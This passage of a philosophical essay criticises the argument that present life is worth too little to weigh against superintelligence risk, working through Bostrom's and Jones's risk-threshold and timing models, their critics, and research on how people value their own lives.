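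A supporter could answer that a life can be good enough, and that falling short of still better lives then stops mattering. This is sensible. Landau notes that the tenth or hundredth unit of a good may hardly matter to someone who already has the first few. But anyone who sets a threshold for "good enough" is no longer judging lives by the best imaginable one. They now need a reason to set the threshold above ordinary life, and how wonderful a better life would be can't be that reason. They would have to explain, for example, why five hundred healthy years would be enough but fifty would not.

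Landau doubts that future people would look back on our lives with horror, and he doubts that we should accept their judgment if they did. Rich people often think that middle-class people have enough money, even though they have less. Adults judge that young children lack autonomy because the children often behave in ways that aren't autonomous, not because adults have more of it. A being far more autonomous than we are might therefore find us autonomous enough. Even if some millionaires find life intolerable without a private jet and caviar, nobody else has to agree with them. By Benatar's own reasoning, the infortunati, who are worse off than we are, would think our lives were splendid, and Landau sees no reason to prefer the opinion of an imaginary luckier species to theirs.

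### People who lived before us

Anyone who judges lives by the best imaginable one must conclude that nearly everyone who has ever lived has lived futilely. A weaver in 1800 who imagined painless surgery, clean tap water and a good chance of reaching eighty could have called her own life futile. Most people now would say her life was hard and she deserved better, but if she sang in a choir and had children she loved, they would not say she had little to lose by dying at 25.

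This question came up in an online argument about a future crowded with digital minds. One participant said that another seemed to think the typical human life in history was not worth living, and that he must see himself as a rare exception. The second replied that he would prefer those lives to have been better, not more numerous. He could consistently wish that the weaver had lived a better life without thinking hers was worthless.

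A translator who joined the discussion could not say whether the good in their life had outweighed the bad. If somebody had proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would have asked why on earth anyone would want to. But they had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and were not ready to die. They doubted that their life had been worth starting but had reasons to continue it.

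Supporters of the futility argument could accept the conclusion and say that most past lives were terrible. That may be true for many people who were starving or enslaved. But the cause would be hunger and slavery, and it is possible to end both without curing ageing.

### The shape of a life

Complaints about commuting, queues and laundry concern the average moment. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that a life isn't simply worth the sum of its moments. For example, two people might each live eighty years, with each twenty-year stretch scored for how well it goes. One person's scores are 2, 4, 6, 8, from a deprived childhood to a happy old age, and the other's are 8, 6, 4, 2. Both add up to 20, but Velleman thinks most people would say the improving life is better.

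Someone who judges a life by adding up its moments could object that people here are assuming, without saying so, that a happy old age is happier than a happy childhood. Velleman doubts it. He thinks that people, if asked, would simply say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. He offers this as a reasonable opinion and doesn't claim to have proved it.

Velleman thinks the explanation lies in how events are connected, and that timing alone matters little. A politician choosing between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties might not care which he gets, but he would if he learned that the later success would be the culmination of a long struggle and the earlier one would come just before a collapse. Velleman also compares two people who each go through ten miserable years of marriage and then become happy. One divorces, finds happiness with somebody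 else, and regards the ten years as wasted. The other stays and comes to see the bad years as the foundation of a good marriage. Their lives may be equally good day by day, but Velleman prefers the one in which the early efforts contribute to the later happiness.

Thomas Edison's work shows how misleading the average moment can be. In Landau's retelling, Edison failed more than nine thousand times before he developed an effective battery, so a researcher who observed a random trial would almost certainly have seen a failure. Landau thinks the work made Edison's life better, because he achieved what he most wanted. On Wolf's account of meaning, too, a few hours a week with the right people or the right work may matter more than all the hours spent on the bus.

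A pessimist can also use Velleman's argument. If it is bad for a life to get worse, ageing does more harm than the sum of its aches and illnesses, because it makes so many long lives end in decline. Benatar complains in his essay that people spend a very short time in their prime and most of their lives getting weaker. Ending ageing might therefore improve the shape of people's lives as well as their length. But lives don't decline in every respect at once. A woman may go deaf in the same decade that she makes up with her brother and finishes her best work. And a person who dies halfway through bringing up a child or writing a book loses more than time, because death wastes some of their earlier effort.

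### What outsiders get wrong

Supporters who judge ordinary life by a transformed one are in roughly the position of healthy people judging the lives of the sick. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) tested how well outsiders judge patients' lives. They interviewed 414 patients at four American medical centres and asked how much time each would give up in exchange for excellent health. A patient who valued a year in their current health and nine months in excellent health equally was willing to give up three months.

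Only 30.7% of the patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 68.6% would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. On average, they thought a year in their present health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. The people who would make medical decisions for them expected them to give up about 18 days more than they would, and a fifth of these people were wrong by three months or more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time.

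Six per cent of the patients, however, would have preferred two weeks or less of excellent health to a year in their present state, so they apparently found that state close to worthless or worse. The study could not include people too ill or confused to understand the question. An earlier study, *Health values of the seriously ill*, covered 1,438 sicker patients, from a group in which half were expected to die within six months. They were willing to give up more time, valuing a year in their present health at about 8.8 months of excellent health.

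Fear of dying may well explain some of the answers, and a pessimist might say it explains them all. But patients who thought even healthy time was worse than nothing should have asked for as little of it as possible, and few came anywhere near that.

Tsevat's explanation, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, was that people tend to get used to illnesses and disabilities they might once have considered unendurable. He and his colleagues had earlier asked people with AIDS or HIV the same kind of question. Many refused to trade any time for better health, and their answers changed little as the disease progressed. Landau cites research suggesting that people who become paraplegic are as happy after about a year as they were before, but other studies have found that many people adapt to such losses only partly or not at all.

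Benatar distrusts people's ratings of their own lives partly because people adapt to their circumstances. Landau replies that an imperfect measure can still be informative. Benatar is surely right that people can adapt to a real deprivation. A girl whose parents never let her learn to read may not miss books, but her contentment doesn't show that she is missing nothing. A pessimist can say that everyone alive today is like her, but her deprivation is a reason to teach her to read, and it would be monstrous to conclude from it that she has little to lose by dying.

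### Goods that nobody has had

Bostrom develops a related thought in *Letter from Utopia*, where a future self asks readers to imagine a world without music, and then to wonder what other harmonies they might lack the ears to hear. The future self says their best moments are no closer to its own life than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. If this is right, people cannot judge what they are missing, and the contentment of elderly patients is not evidence that ordinary life is nearly as good as life can get.

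People probably underestimate goods they have never had. A man deaf from birth can't know from experience what a string quartet is like. But he knows what it is like to laugh with his friends, and a hearing person who told him that this was worthless without music would be wrong. His ignorance leaves him uncertain about how good a life can be, but how much he would lose by dying depends on how far the value of his own life is from zero.

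New experiences can sometimes change a person's view of where zero is. Someone who recovers from a depression that began in childhood may realise for the first time how bad they used to feel. Technology that transformed our minds might give all of us the same shock, but the case of depression gives little reason to expect it. People who recover usually discover that they had been missing what many others already had, and for all of us to be wrong in the same way, those others would have to be miserable too.

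One line of the letter seems to support the futility argument. The future self describes its pleasures as a kind of rain and says that "One drop would justify and set right a human life", as though a human life needed justifying. But the letter ends by saying that human life at its best is wonderful. It also warns readers to approach the light with care and to swerve if they smell their wings singeing.

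In *The delusion behind upgrading humanity or ending it*, Michael Hauskeller argues that transhumanists and antinatalists both believe life as it is now isn't good enough to be truly worth living, and differ only about what to do about it. He thinks both groups misunderstand human nature, because people want a healthy amount of suffering and setbacks in their lives.

His diagnosis fits supporters of the futility argument very well but transhumanists less well. Bostrom can call human life wonderful and still want something better. The idea of a healthy dose also suits some hardships better than others. A climber may want the mountain to be difficult, but nobody wants any amount of bone cancer. Hauskeller himself says that life is pretty good for many people but very bad for many more, which a pessimist could cite as support.

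### The cosmic standard

Benatar measures the meaning of people's lives by two standards. In an interview with Oxford University Press (2017), he accepts that people can find meaning on Earth and says that this makes life go "much less badly than it otherwise would". He denies that life has any cosmic meaning, a purpose beyond the human one. Lougheed (2023) explains in *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism* that such a life would have to make a positive difference to the entire universe, forever. Benatar thinks this is the most important kind of meaning, so he considers lacking it very bad for us and one reason not to have children.

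Transformed people would fail by this standard too, and it is hard to see why anyone should want to meet it. Landau points out that people who think love is necessary for a meaningful life don't think a person has to love everyone. Most of us don't mind having no effect on our neighbours' household chores, and the universe beyond Earth is, so far as we know, mostly dead matter. Landau imagines every other galaxy vanishing overnight. We would then affect a much larger share of what exists, but our lives would surely be no more meaningful. He thinks Benatar gives no good reason to adopt his standard, though he doesn't think the standard is contradictory.

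In *How Human Life Matters in the Universe*, Trisel (2019) argues instead that human beings have some cosmic meaning because they have gone beyond their limits. He thinks human life could gain more cosmic meaning through fundamental discoveries, such as how life began.

Thaddeus Metz grants that our lives have no cosmic meaning but thinks this isn't worth regretting. According to Lougheed, Metz holds that the closer people come to having a good, the more reasonable it is to be sad about missing it. Someone who puts a winning lottery ticket through the wash has much more to regret than someone who lives where there has never been a lottery. Lougheed objects that people can reasonably be sad about dying, or about not living for many thousands of years, even though they never came close to immortality or to so long a life.

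Either view could appeal to people who hope for advanced technology. If Metz is right, dying at eighty becomes more regrettable as a cure for ageing gets closer, and if Lougheed is right, it was very regrettable all along. But people can have excellent reasons to regret missing something good without having lost what they already had, just as the owner of the ruined ticket still has a house and some savings.

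Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, explains why a huge universe makes people feel small and why that feeling is misleading. He distinguishes a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention it deserves. Pain is just as bad in a large universe as in a small one, so size makes no difference to value. Other valuable things can reduce our significance by competing with us for attention, but most of the universe seems to contain nothing of value. Kahane concludes that if there is no life elsewhere, human beings have immense cosmic significance, because they may be the most valuable thing there is. He doesn't claim to know that we are alone, but nobody has yet found evidence of life elsewhere.

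Kahane's distinction also applies to comparisons with a better future. After a terrible accident, he says, it would be wrong to fuss about a stain on your suit. The stain is as bad as before, but it no longer deserves attention. Similarly, a person who thinks about billions of people living happily for a thousand years may find it hard to care about a bus driver's knees, and may even be right to think about the billions first. But Kahane holds that a thing's surroundings can change its significance without changing its intrinsic value, so the driver would lose just as much by dying tomorrow, whether or not anybody else lives to be a thousand.

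## How much risk a low value of present life would justify

Suppose someone offers the bus driver a gamble that will either give him a far better life or kill him at once. As before, b is the value of the rest of his life as it is going. Let s be the value of success and c the value of catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the gamble is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × s + p × c.

He does better on average by accepting as long as this comes to more than b. Solving for p gives the risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the gamble is still worth taking:

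p* = (s − b) ÷ (s − c).

If catastrophe means only death, c is 0 and the threshold becomes

p* = 1 − (b ÷ s).

The smallest chance of success he should accept is therefore b ÷ s. If his present life is worth 10 and success would bring the good knees and better job, worth 25, he needs at least a 40% chance of success, so he can accept up to a 60% risk of death. If success would bring the thousand-year life, worth 10,000, he needs only a 0.1% chance, so he can accept up to a 99.9% risk.

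Most people would refuse a 99.9% risk of death, and they may be right. On this formula, a guaranteed 10 is exactly as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000, and anyone averse to risk will disagree. The formula also compares the gamble only with carrying on as before. If the driver could get the same knees from a safer surgeon, he would have no reason to take a 60% risk, whatever his threshold.

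### When present life is worth something, nothing or less

As long as the rest of the driver's life is worth more than zero, some risks are too high. If it is worth 10 and success is worth 25, a 99% risk of death is a terrible bet, because its expected value is only 0.25. To justify it, a pessimist would have to show that the rest of the driver's life is worth no more than that.

If b is exactly zero, the threshold is 100%, and any chance of success, even one in a billion, is enough to justify the risk. The futility argument assumes this case, in which losing present life would mean losing nothing of value.

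If b is negative, the threshold rises above 100%. With b at −10 and s at 25, it is 140%. No probability can be that high, so the driver should accept the gamble even if it is certain to kill him. Death is worth 0 to him and living on is worth −10, so being killed by an asteroid would also leave him better off. A supporter who argues from a negative b therefore doesn't need step 4, the promise of a far better life, to conclude that a catastrophe would be an improvement. The technology matters only as a reason to prefer a gamble that might succeed to an asteroid. On most survey estimates of the neutral point, b is negative for some people and positive for many more.

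Someone who is unsure whether the pessimists are right can average the possible values of his life, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Suppose the driver sees a one-in-five chance that the rest of his life is worth −10, and otherwise thinks it is worth 10. The average is 6, which raises his threshold for the prize of 25 from 60% to 76%. Even this serious doubt about the value of his life doesn't justify taking a risk above 76%.

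### What each complaint does to the threshold

The complaints about suffering, death and repetition affect the threshold in different ways. Suppose the driver has n years left, each worth v, and success would give him N years, each worth V. Then

b ÷ s = (n × v) ÷ (N × V).

Suffering lowers v. If the technology would end the suffering, V stays high and the threshold rises. If people would suffer just as much afterwards, V falls along with v and the threshold does not change.

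Death limits the number of years a person has left (n), which raises the threshold of acceptable risk even if every year is wonderful. An 85-year-old woman with five happy years left would be risking only those five for a chance of perhaps 1,400. Her threshold is 99.6%, and it would be the same if all the years, both the five and the 1,400, were merely tolerable.

Repetition can lower the threshold because it reduces the value of later years more than earlier ones, and the gamble would mostly add later years. Suppose each year is worth 1% less than the one before. Forty years are then worth about 33 years at full value, and 1,400 years are worth only about 100. This lowers the threshold for risking 40 years to gain 1,400 from 97% to 67%. Unless the technology also keeps life interesting, people who are most bothered by repetition have less reason to gamble than people who don't mind it.

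### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery, in reply to writers who liken it to Russian roulette. Refusing superintelligence, unlike refusing to play roulette, does not make people safe, because about 170,000 already die every day. In his example, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months without bypass surgery, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers many healthier years. Whether and when to operate depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

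The comparison to surgery fits a man with a failing heart better than it fits most of humanity. A patient with months to live can't wait ten years for a better surgeon, but the average person alive today probably can. The patient also risks only his own life, and he can refuse the operation.

Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He then supposes that superintelligence would end ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for an average of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. The threshold is

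1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the threshold would be 1 − (40 ÷ 60), or 33%.

Bostrom weights the years before and after the launch to allow for changes in the quality of life. If a present year is only half as good as a later one, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6% for the 1,400-year prize, and from 33% to 67% for the 60-year prize. This changes the decision only for someone whose estimate of the risk falls between the old and new thresholds, a range of 1.5 percentage points for the larger prize and a third of all possible probabilities for the smaller one. Supporters of the futility argument therefore have little need to claim that ordinary life is poor if they promise a thousand years of youth, but they rely heavily on that claim if they expect only a couple of extra decades.

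Bostrom also considers people who discount the future by 3% a year, which means that a year of life a century from now matters to them about a twentieth as much as this one. To them, an average of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. The highest risk worth accepting for them is 44%, and it rises to 72% if present years are half as good as later ones. So a low view of present life greatly raises the risk that impatient people would accept, even when they could gain an average lifespan of 1,400 years. It is doubtful that people should be this impatient about their own lives, since a woman who reaches 140 will presumably care about that year as much as she cares about this one.

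### Waiting for better odds

People can also launch later. In Bostrom's next model, researchers make superintelligence safer each year, but some of the people waiting for it die. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe if people launch today, m0 the present yearly death rate (1 in 40), and m1 the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, its continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g). The launch date that gives people the most years on average is

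T = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

Take a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. Then r is 0.1054, and

T = (1 ÷ 0.1054) × ln[0.5 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243] ≈ 9.4 years.

By then the risk has fallen to about 19%.

Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 19%, because another year's delay would then lose about as many lives as it saved. In the first year, research cuts the risk by five percentage points, from 50% to 45%. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in an immediate launch anyway, so the loss from delay is only about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. At 19%, another year of research removes only about two points of risk. The loss from delay is also about two points, because four in five of the people who die that year would have survived a launch.

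In this case, launching immediately gives people an average of 700 more years, and launching after 9.4 years, the best time, gives them about 910. Launching after 20 years still gives them about 813. Waiting becomes worse than launching immediately only after about 28 years.

People should stop waiting when the risk falls to about 19%, regardless of where it started. That would take 13.8 years from a starting risk of 80% and eight months from 20%.

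The table applies Bostrom's formulas to the same case, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and varies the value of a year of present life. Each year of life after a successful launch is always worth 1. The thresholds apply to a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Value of a present year | Threshold for 1,400 years | Best wait for 1,400 years | Threshold for 60 years | Best wait for 60 years |
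|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 9.4 years | 33.3% | 19.5 years |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 9.2 years | 66.7% | 12.9 years |
| 0 | 100% | 9.1 years | 100% | 9.1 years |
| −1 | over 100% | 8.8 years | over 100% | 4.2 years |

If present life were worthless, the best launch date for the 1,400-year prize would be about three months earlier. Even if each present year were as bad as a later year would be good, people should still wait 8.8 years. Someone who gets nothing out of the present has nothing to enjoy while waiting, but an immediate launch would give them only a 50% chance of the future they want. The main drawback of waiting is that people die before the launch, and the number who die doesn't depend on whether they were enjoying their lives. Tim Freeman based his 1996 objection to Yudkowsky on much the same idea.

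Bostrom shows that this holds however good the future would be. Even if its value were infinite, launching at once is best only if the risk is below m0 ÷ (m0 + r), which is about 19% when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. So even if supporters of the futility argument are right that present life is worthless and the future would be wonderful, they would be wrong to accept a 50% risk today.

Pessimism about present life makes more difference when the prize is small or people are impatient. If present life is worth nothing, the launch for the 60-year prize comes about ten years earlier. For people who discount the future by 3% a year, the same assumption shortens the best wait for the 1,400-year prize from 11.3 years to 3.6.

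All this depends on whether waiting makes the launch safer. If the 50% risk fell by only 1% a year, launching at once would be best. But if the risk started at 95%, the best wait would be 31.4 years even at that slow pace (Bostrom's table lists 14.3, an error that a reader noticed). Very fast progress also makes the best wait short, because the risk soon becomes low. If research halved a 50% risk every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years.

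Nobody knows which of these rates is realistic. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. In his main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, which developers can cut to 8% by first putting all their computing power into safety research for up to a year. But he takes the scenario's figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as those judgements imply, developers can't keep the monthly risk under his proposed ceiling and also finish within a year of the original date. Gan also notes that a pause doesn't remove the danger from powerful models already in use. That danger is a reason to wait less, and Bostrom's simple timing model leaves it out.

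Another simplification, which works in the opposite direction, is that Bostrom's model gives a child and a ninety-year-old the same 2.5% risk of dying each year. The actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait in the main example would be about 19 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait on these assumptions is between 9.4 and 19 years.

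Bostrom also considers what happens if safety doesn't improve at a steady rate. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have built a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the system is ten years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years before deployment. He thinks the length of the pause should depend on safety tests, with an earlier launch if the system passes and a later one if it keeps failing. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice is good only if the people in charge would actually pause before deployment, and he admits that competition might leave them little room to do so.

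### Other ways to stay alive

Yudkowsky and Soares object that "now or never" is a false choice. They compare accepting the gamble to jumping off a cliff because the altitude makes you uncomfortable, when you could look for another way down the mountain. This objection counts against anyone who uses the 97% figure to argue for launching today, but not against the timing model, in which people can wait.

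People who oppose taking such a risk usually propose delaying the technology rather than banning it permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people had found adequate protections against its dangers. The paper acknowledges that the world would forgo some benefits of AI in the meantime.

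Bostrom's timing model shows what people now alive would stand to gain or lose from such a delay. Suppose a ban lasted 30 years and research cut the risk by 10% a year. If the risk today is 95%, launching now would give people an average of 70 more years, and the ban would give them about 656. If the risk today is 10%, launching now would give them 1,260 and the ban about 680. Yudkowsky and Soares think a launch would almost certainly end in disaster, so they should favour the ban even if they cared only about people now alive. The treaty's drafters report that many people put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, and at that level the ban would cost people now alive nearly half of their expected years. Two people can therefore agree completely about how good present life is and still disagree about the ban because they disagree about the risk. (Counting future generations would make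 the ban look better.)

The other routes that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend would raise b and so lower the threshold. If ordinary medicine and narrow AI tools added 20 years to people's lives, the threshold for the 1,400-year prize would fall only from 97.1% to 95.7%. A realistic chance of reaching the same long life without the gamble would lower it much further.

Brain preservation might offer such a chance. The writer of the 2026 essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* argues that large risks stop looking reasonable once death is less certain, and reports surveys that the writer and colleagues carried out. The neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories. The doctors typically put the chance that a patient preserved in this way could ever be revived at 25%. If everyone could count on a 25% chance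 of revival into a 1,400-year life, b would be

40 + (0.25 × 1,400) = 390,

and the threshold would be 72%. Delay would also cost less, since a person who died while waiting would keep a quarter of their chance at the long life.

That is a generous reading of the surveys. No one has revived a preserved patient, and a doctor who thinks revival might be possible in principle isn't predicting that any particular patient will wake up. But the essay's writer makes a fair point against people who place great hopes in superintelligence. If superintelligence could reverse ageing throughout a living body, it is odd to be sure that it could do nothing for a well-preserved brain.

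Bostrom agrees with much of this. In replies to readers, he said that progress in brain preservation, or preferably in longevity medicine, would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that preservation techniques already work, but hardly anyone signs up for them, and longevity research has been slow. His paper imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly delay superintelligence for 50 years, with no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would bring today. One reader complained that he treats such breakthroughs as a side case and never estimates how likely they are. The complaint is reasonable, because a patient considering dangerous surgery would want to know the chance that a pill will soon do the same job.

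### Where the 1,400 years come from

The 97% figure also depends on the size of the promised gain. When a reader suggested that 1,400 years was arbitrary, Bostrom replied that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. In the simple model, increasing the promised 1,400 years to a million would raise the threshold to 99.996%. But for people who discount the future by 3% a year, even an increase from 1,400 years to a billion raises the threshold only from 44% to 45%.

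Bostrom calls his estimate conservative, because superintelligence might also reduce accidents and infectious disease. But 1,400 years is an average, and the gains could be very unevenly distributed. Another reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the long lives. The average person would then gain less than five hours, and the threshold for humanity as a whole would be about one in 80,000. If one person in a hundred received them, the threshold would be 25%. Both examples are deliberately extreme, but they show that a successful launch has to both produce a cure for ageing and get it to most people before they die.

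### What the 97% does not show

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström raises several objections to Bostrom's paper, one of which is that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what else they want. Häggström suspects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that imposing the gamble on them anyway, on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests, would be unacceptable paternalism.

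Häggström cites no survey, so his claim about what people would say is a guess, though a plausible one. If he is right, the threshold formula helps show what their refusal would mean. Someone who cared only about the average number of years they would live, and who believed the offer, could have a threshold as low as 1% only if 40 years were worth 99% as much to them as 1,400. Few people can believe that. They might instead think a catastrophe far worse than their own death, but with b at 40 and s at 1,400, a 1% threshold would require c to be about −134,600. More probably, they distrust the promise, dislike staking everything on an average, or want their children and their country to outlive them. None of these reasons is obviously confused, and Bostrom's simple model leaves them all out.

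Häggström also criticises Bostrom for considering only people who already exist. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and leaves other moral views for future work. Häggström calls this passage a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish reckless-looking conclusions and then explain that he was only working out what follows from one point of view. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first, particularly if a disaster might happen before he publishes the others. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he dreads policymakers using the paper as a guide.

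In reply to similar complaints from other readers, Bostrom says that philosophers commonly work out what follows from a serious moral view without endorsing it, and that his earlier papers did this for a view that gives great weight to future generations. He also says it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on his simple model. The model shows only that, if its assumptions are true, launching would increase life expectancy up to that level of risk.

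Bostrom's defence of the method is reasonable, since nobody can weigh several moral considerations together without first understanding each one. But Häggström has good reason to worry about how others will use the result. Bostrom put the heading "Acceptable AI-risk" on the table that contains the 97% figure, and a hurried official is more likely to remember the heading than the qualifications.

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He points out that nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and that trying to delay it could push the work into secret or military projects or become a permanent ban. Supporters of the futility argument can cite his high thresholds, but those thresholds come from how long he expects people to live after a successful launch, not from a low opinion of their lives now.

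## Caution, desperation and outcomes worse than extinction

The thresholds of 97% for a 1,400-year life and 33% for a 60-year one apply to risk-neutral people, who care only about the average number of years they will get. Few people are risk-neutral. Bostrom points out that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails. They might still refuse if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year, although that would make the flip a good bet for a risk-neutral person.

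### When extra years are worth less

People might refuse the coin flip because they think a second forty years would be worth less to them than the first forty. Bostrom allows for this by making the value of a life of x years proportional to

x^(1 − γ),

where γ is the curvature, a measure of how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is 0, every year counts equally. Health economists' estimates usually fall between 0.15 and 0.35, and Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value. With b and s measured in years, and death worth 0, the risk threshold becomes

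p* = 1 − (b ÷ s)^0.74.

For someone with 40 years left, this lowers the threshold for the 1,400-year life from 97% to 93%, and the threshold for the 60-year life from 33% to 26%. The first threshold falls only slightly because a 1,400-year life is 35 times as long as a 40-year one and, with this curvature, still worth about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, 0.35, that threshold is 90%.

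The same curvature has a larger effect on timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the curvature lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 11.5 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 15%.

These estimates may understate how cautious people are about sudden death. With a curvature of 0.26, a person with 40 years left should accept an even chance of dying today if winning would give them slightly more than 102 years. Many people would surely refuse. But lowering the larger threshold to a level most people would find reasonable requires a great deal of caution. Lowering it to 30% requires a curvature of about 0.9, and someone that cautious would want a 93% chance of winning before risking immediate death to double their remaining years.

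### Jones on wealth and longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones reaches much lower figures when the benefit is wealth. In his first model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People have to decide when to switch it off.

Jones starts from the value Americans put on their lives, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another rise in income. In this example, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% growth divided by a 1% risk is ten.

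How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money adds less to well-being as people get richer, which the curvature measures. If the curvature is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being whether they are rich or poor. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a total extinction risk of 33%. If the curvature is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%, and if it is 3, after about two and a half years, with a risk of 2%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, they should not switch it on in any of these cases.

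In his second model, people take the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest extinction risk they should accept for four prizes. A halved death rate means people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
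| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling that no amount of money can raise. Longer life makes much more difference. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so halving a 1% death rate lowers the combined rate at which future years lose value from 2% to 1.5%. That alone would justify a risk of

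1 − (1.5 ÷ 2) = 25%.

Jones's 5% and Bostrom's 93% are compatible because Jones's curvature describes how quickly extra money loses value to people, while Bostrom's describes how quickly extra years of life do. Someone may have little use for more money and still want to live much longer.

Jones's second model can also show how much more risk would be acceptable if present life were worth little, as the futility argument has it. If a year of an average American's life is worth nothing today, instead of six years' consumption, his formula raises the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7% to 50%, assuming a curvature of 2 and no gain in lifespan. It goes no higher because ordinary growth of 2% a year would soon make life worth having, and a catastrophe would destroy those better years too.

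Jones notes that poor people should be readier to gamble because they need extra money more, but his formula probably exaggerates how much readier. With a curvature of 2, it makes a year of life worthless to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of curve, cautions that it describes how willing an individual is to exchange consumption now for consumption later, and that humanity's willingness to risk extinction may be quite different.

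An acceptable risk can still be well worth reducing. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger from AI would make sense, even without counting future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

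### Giving the worse outcome more weight

A person might value every year of life equally and still turn down a gamble with a better average. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of a choice between 30 units of some good for certain and an even chance of 100 units or none. The units could be years of healthy life. The gamble averages 50 units, but most people would think it reasonable to take the 30.

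The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of choice permits this. As Mogensen explains, it lets people's decisions depend on their attitude to risk as well as on how likely and how good each outcome is. A function applied to the probabilities represents that attitude. Suppose that a chance q of getting the better outcome counts as q². An even chance then counts as a quarter, so Pettigrew's gamble is worth 25, which is less than the certain 30.

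If death is worth 0, a person who follows this rule should risk their life only when q² × s is more than b. The threshold is therefore

p* = 1 − √(b ÷ s),

which gives 83% for the 1,400-year life and 18% for the 60-year one. The table also combines this rule with Bostrom's curvature, and its last column shows what happens if present years are only half as good as later ones.

| Attitude to risk | 1,400 years | 60 years | 60 years, present years half as good |
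|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97% | 33% | 67% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 93% | 26% | 56% |
| Chances squared | 83% | 18% | 42% |
| Both | 73% | 14% | 33% |

Squaring the chances is only an illustration, and people may be more or less cautious than this rule implies. But whichever rule they follow, a lower opinion of present life makes them much more willing to gamble on the smaller prize. If present life is worth nothing, b is 0 and every threshold in the table rises to 100%, because however cautious people are, they have no reason to protect something worthless, as long as death is the worst that can happen to them.

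According to Mogensen, Buchak also thinks that people should be cautious by default when choosing for others, especially when their decisions mainly affect future people. A mountaineer who takes large risks when climbing alone would then have to be more careful when leading a party of strangers.

### When death is not the worst outcome

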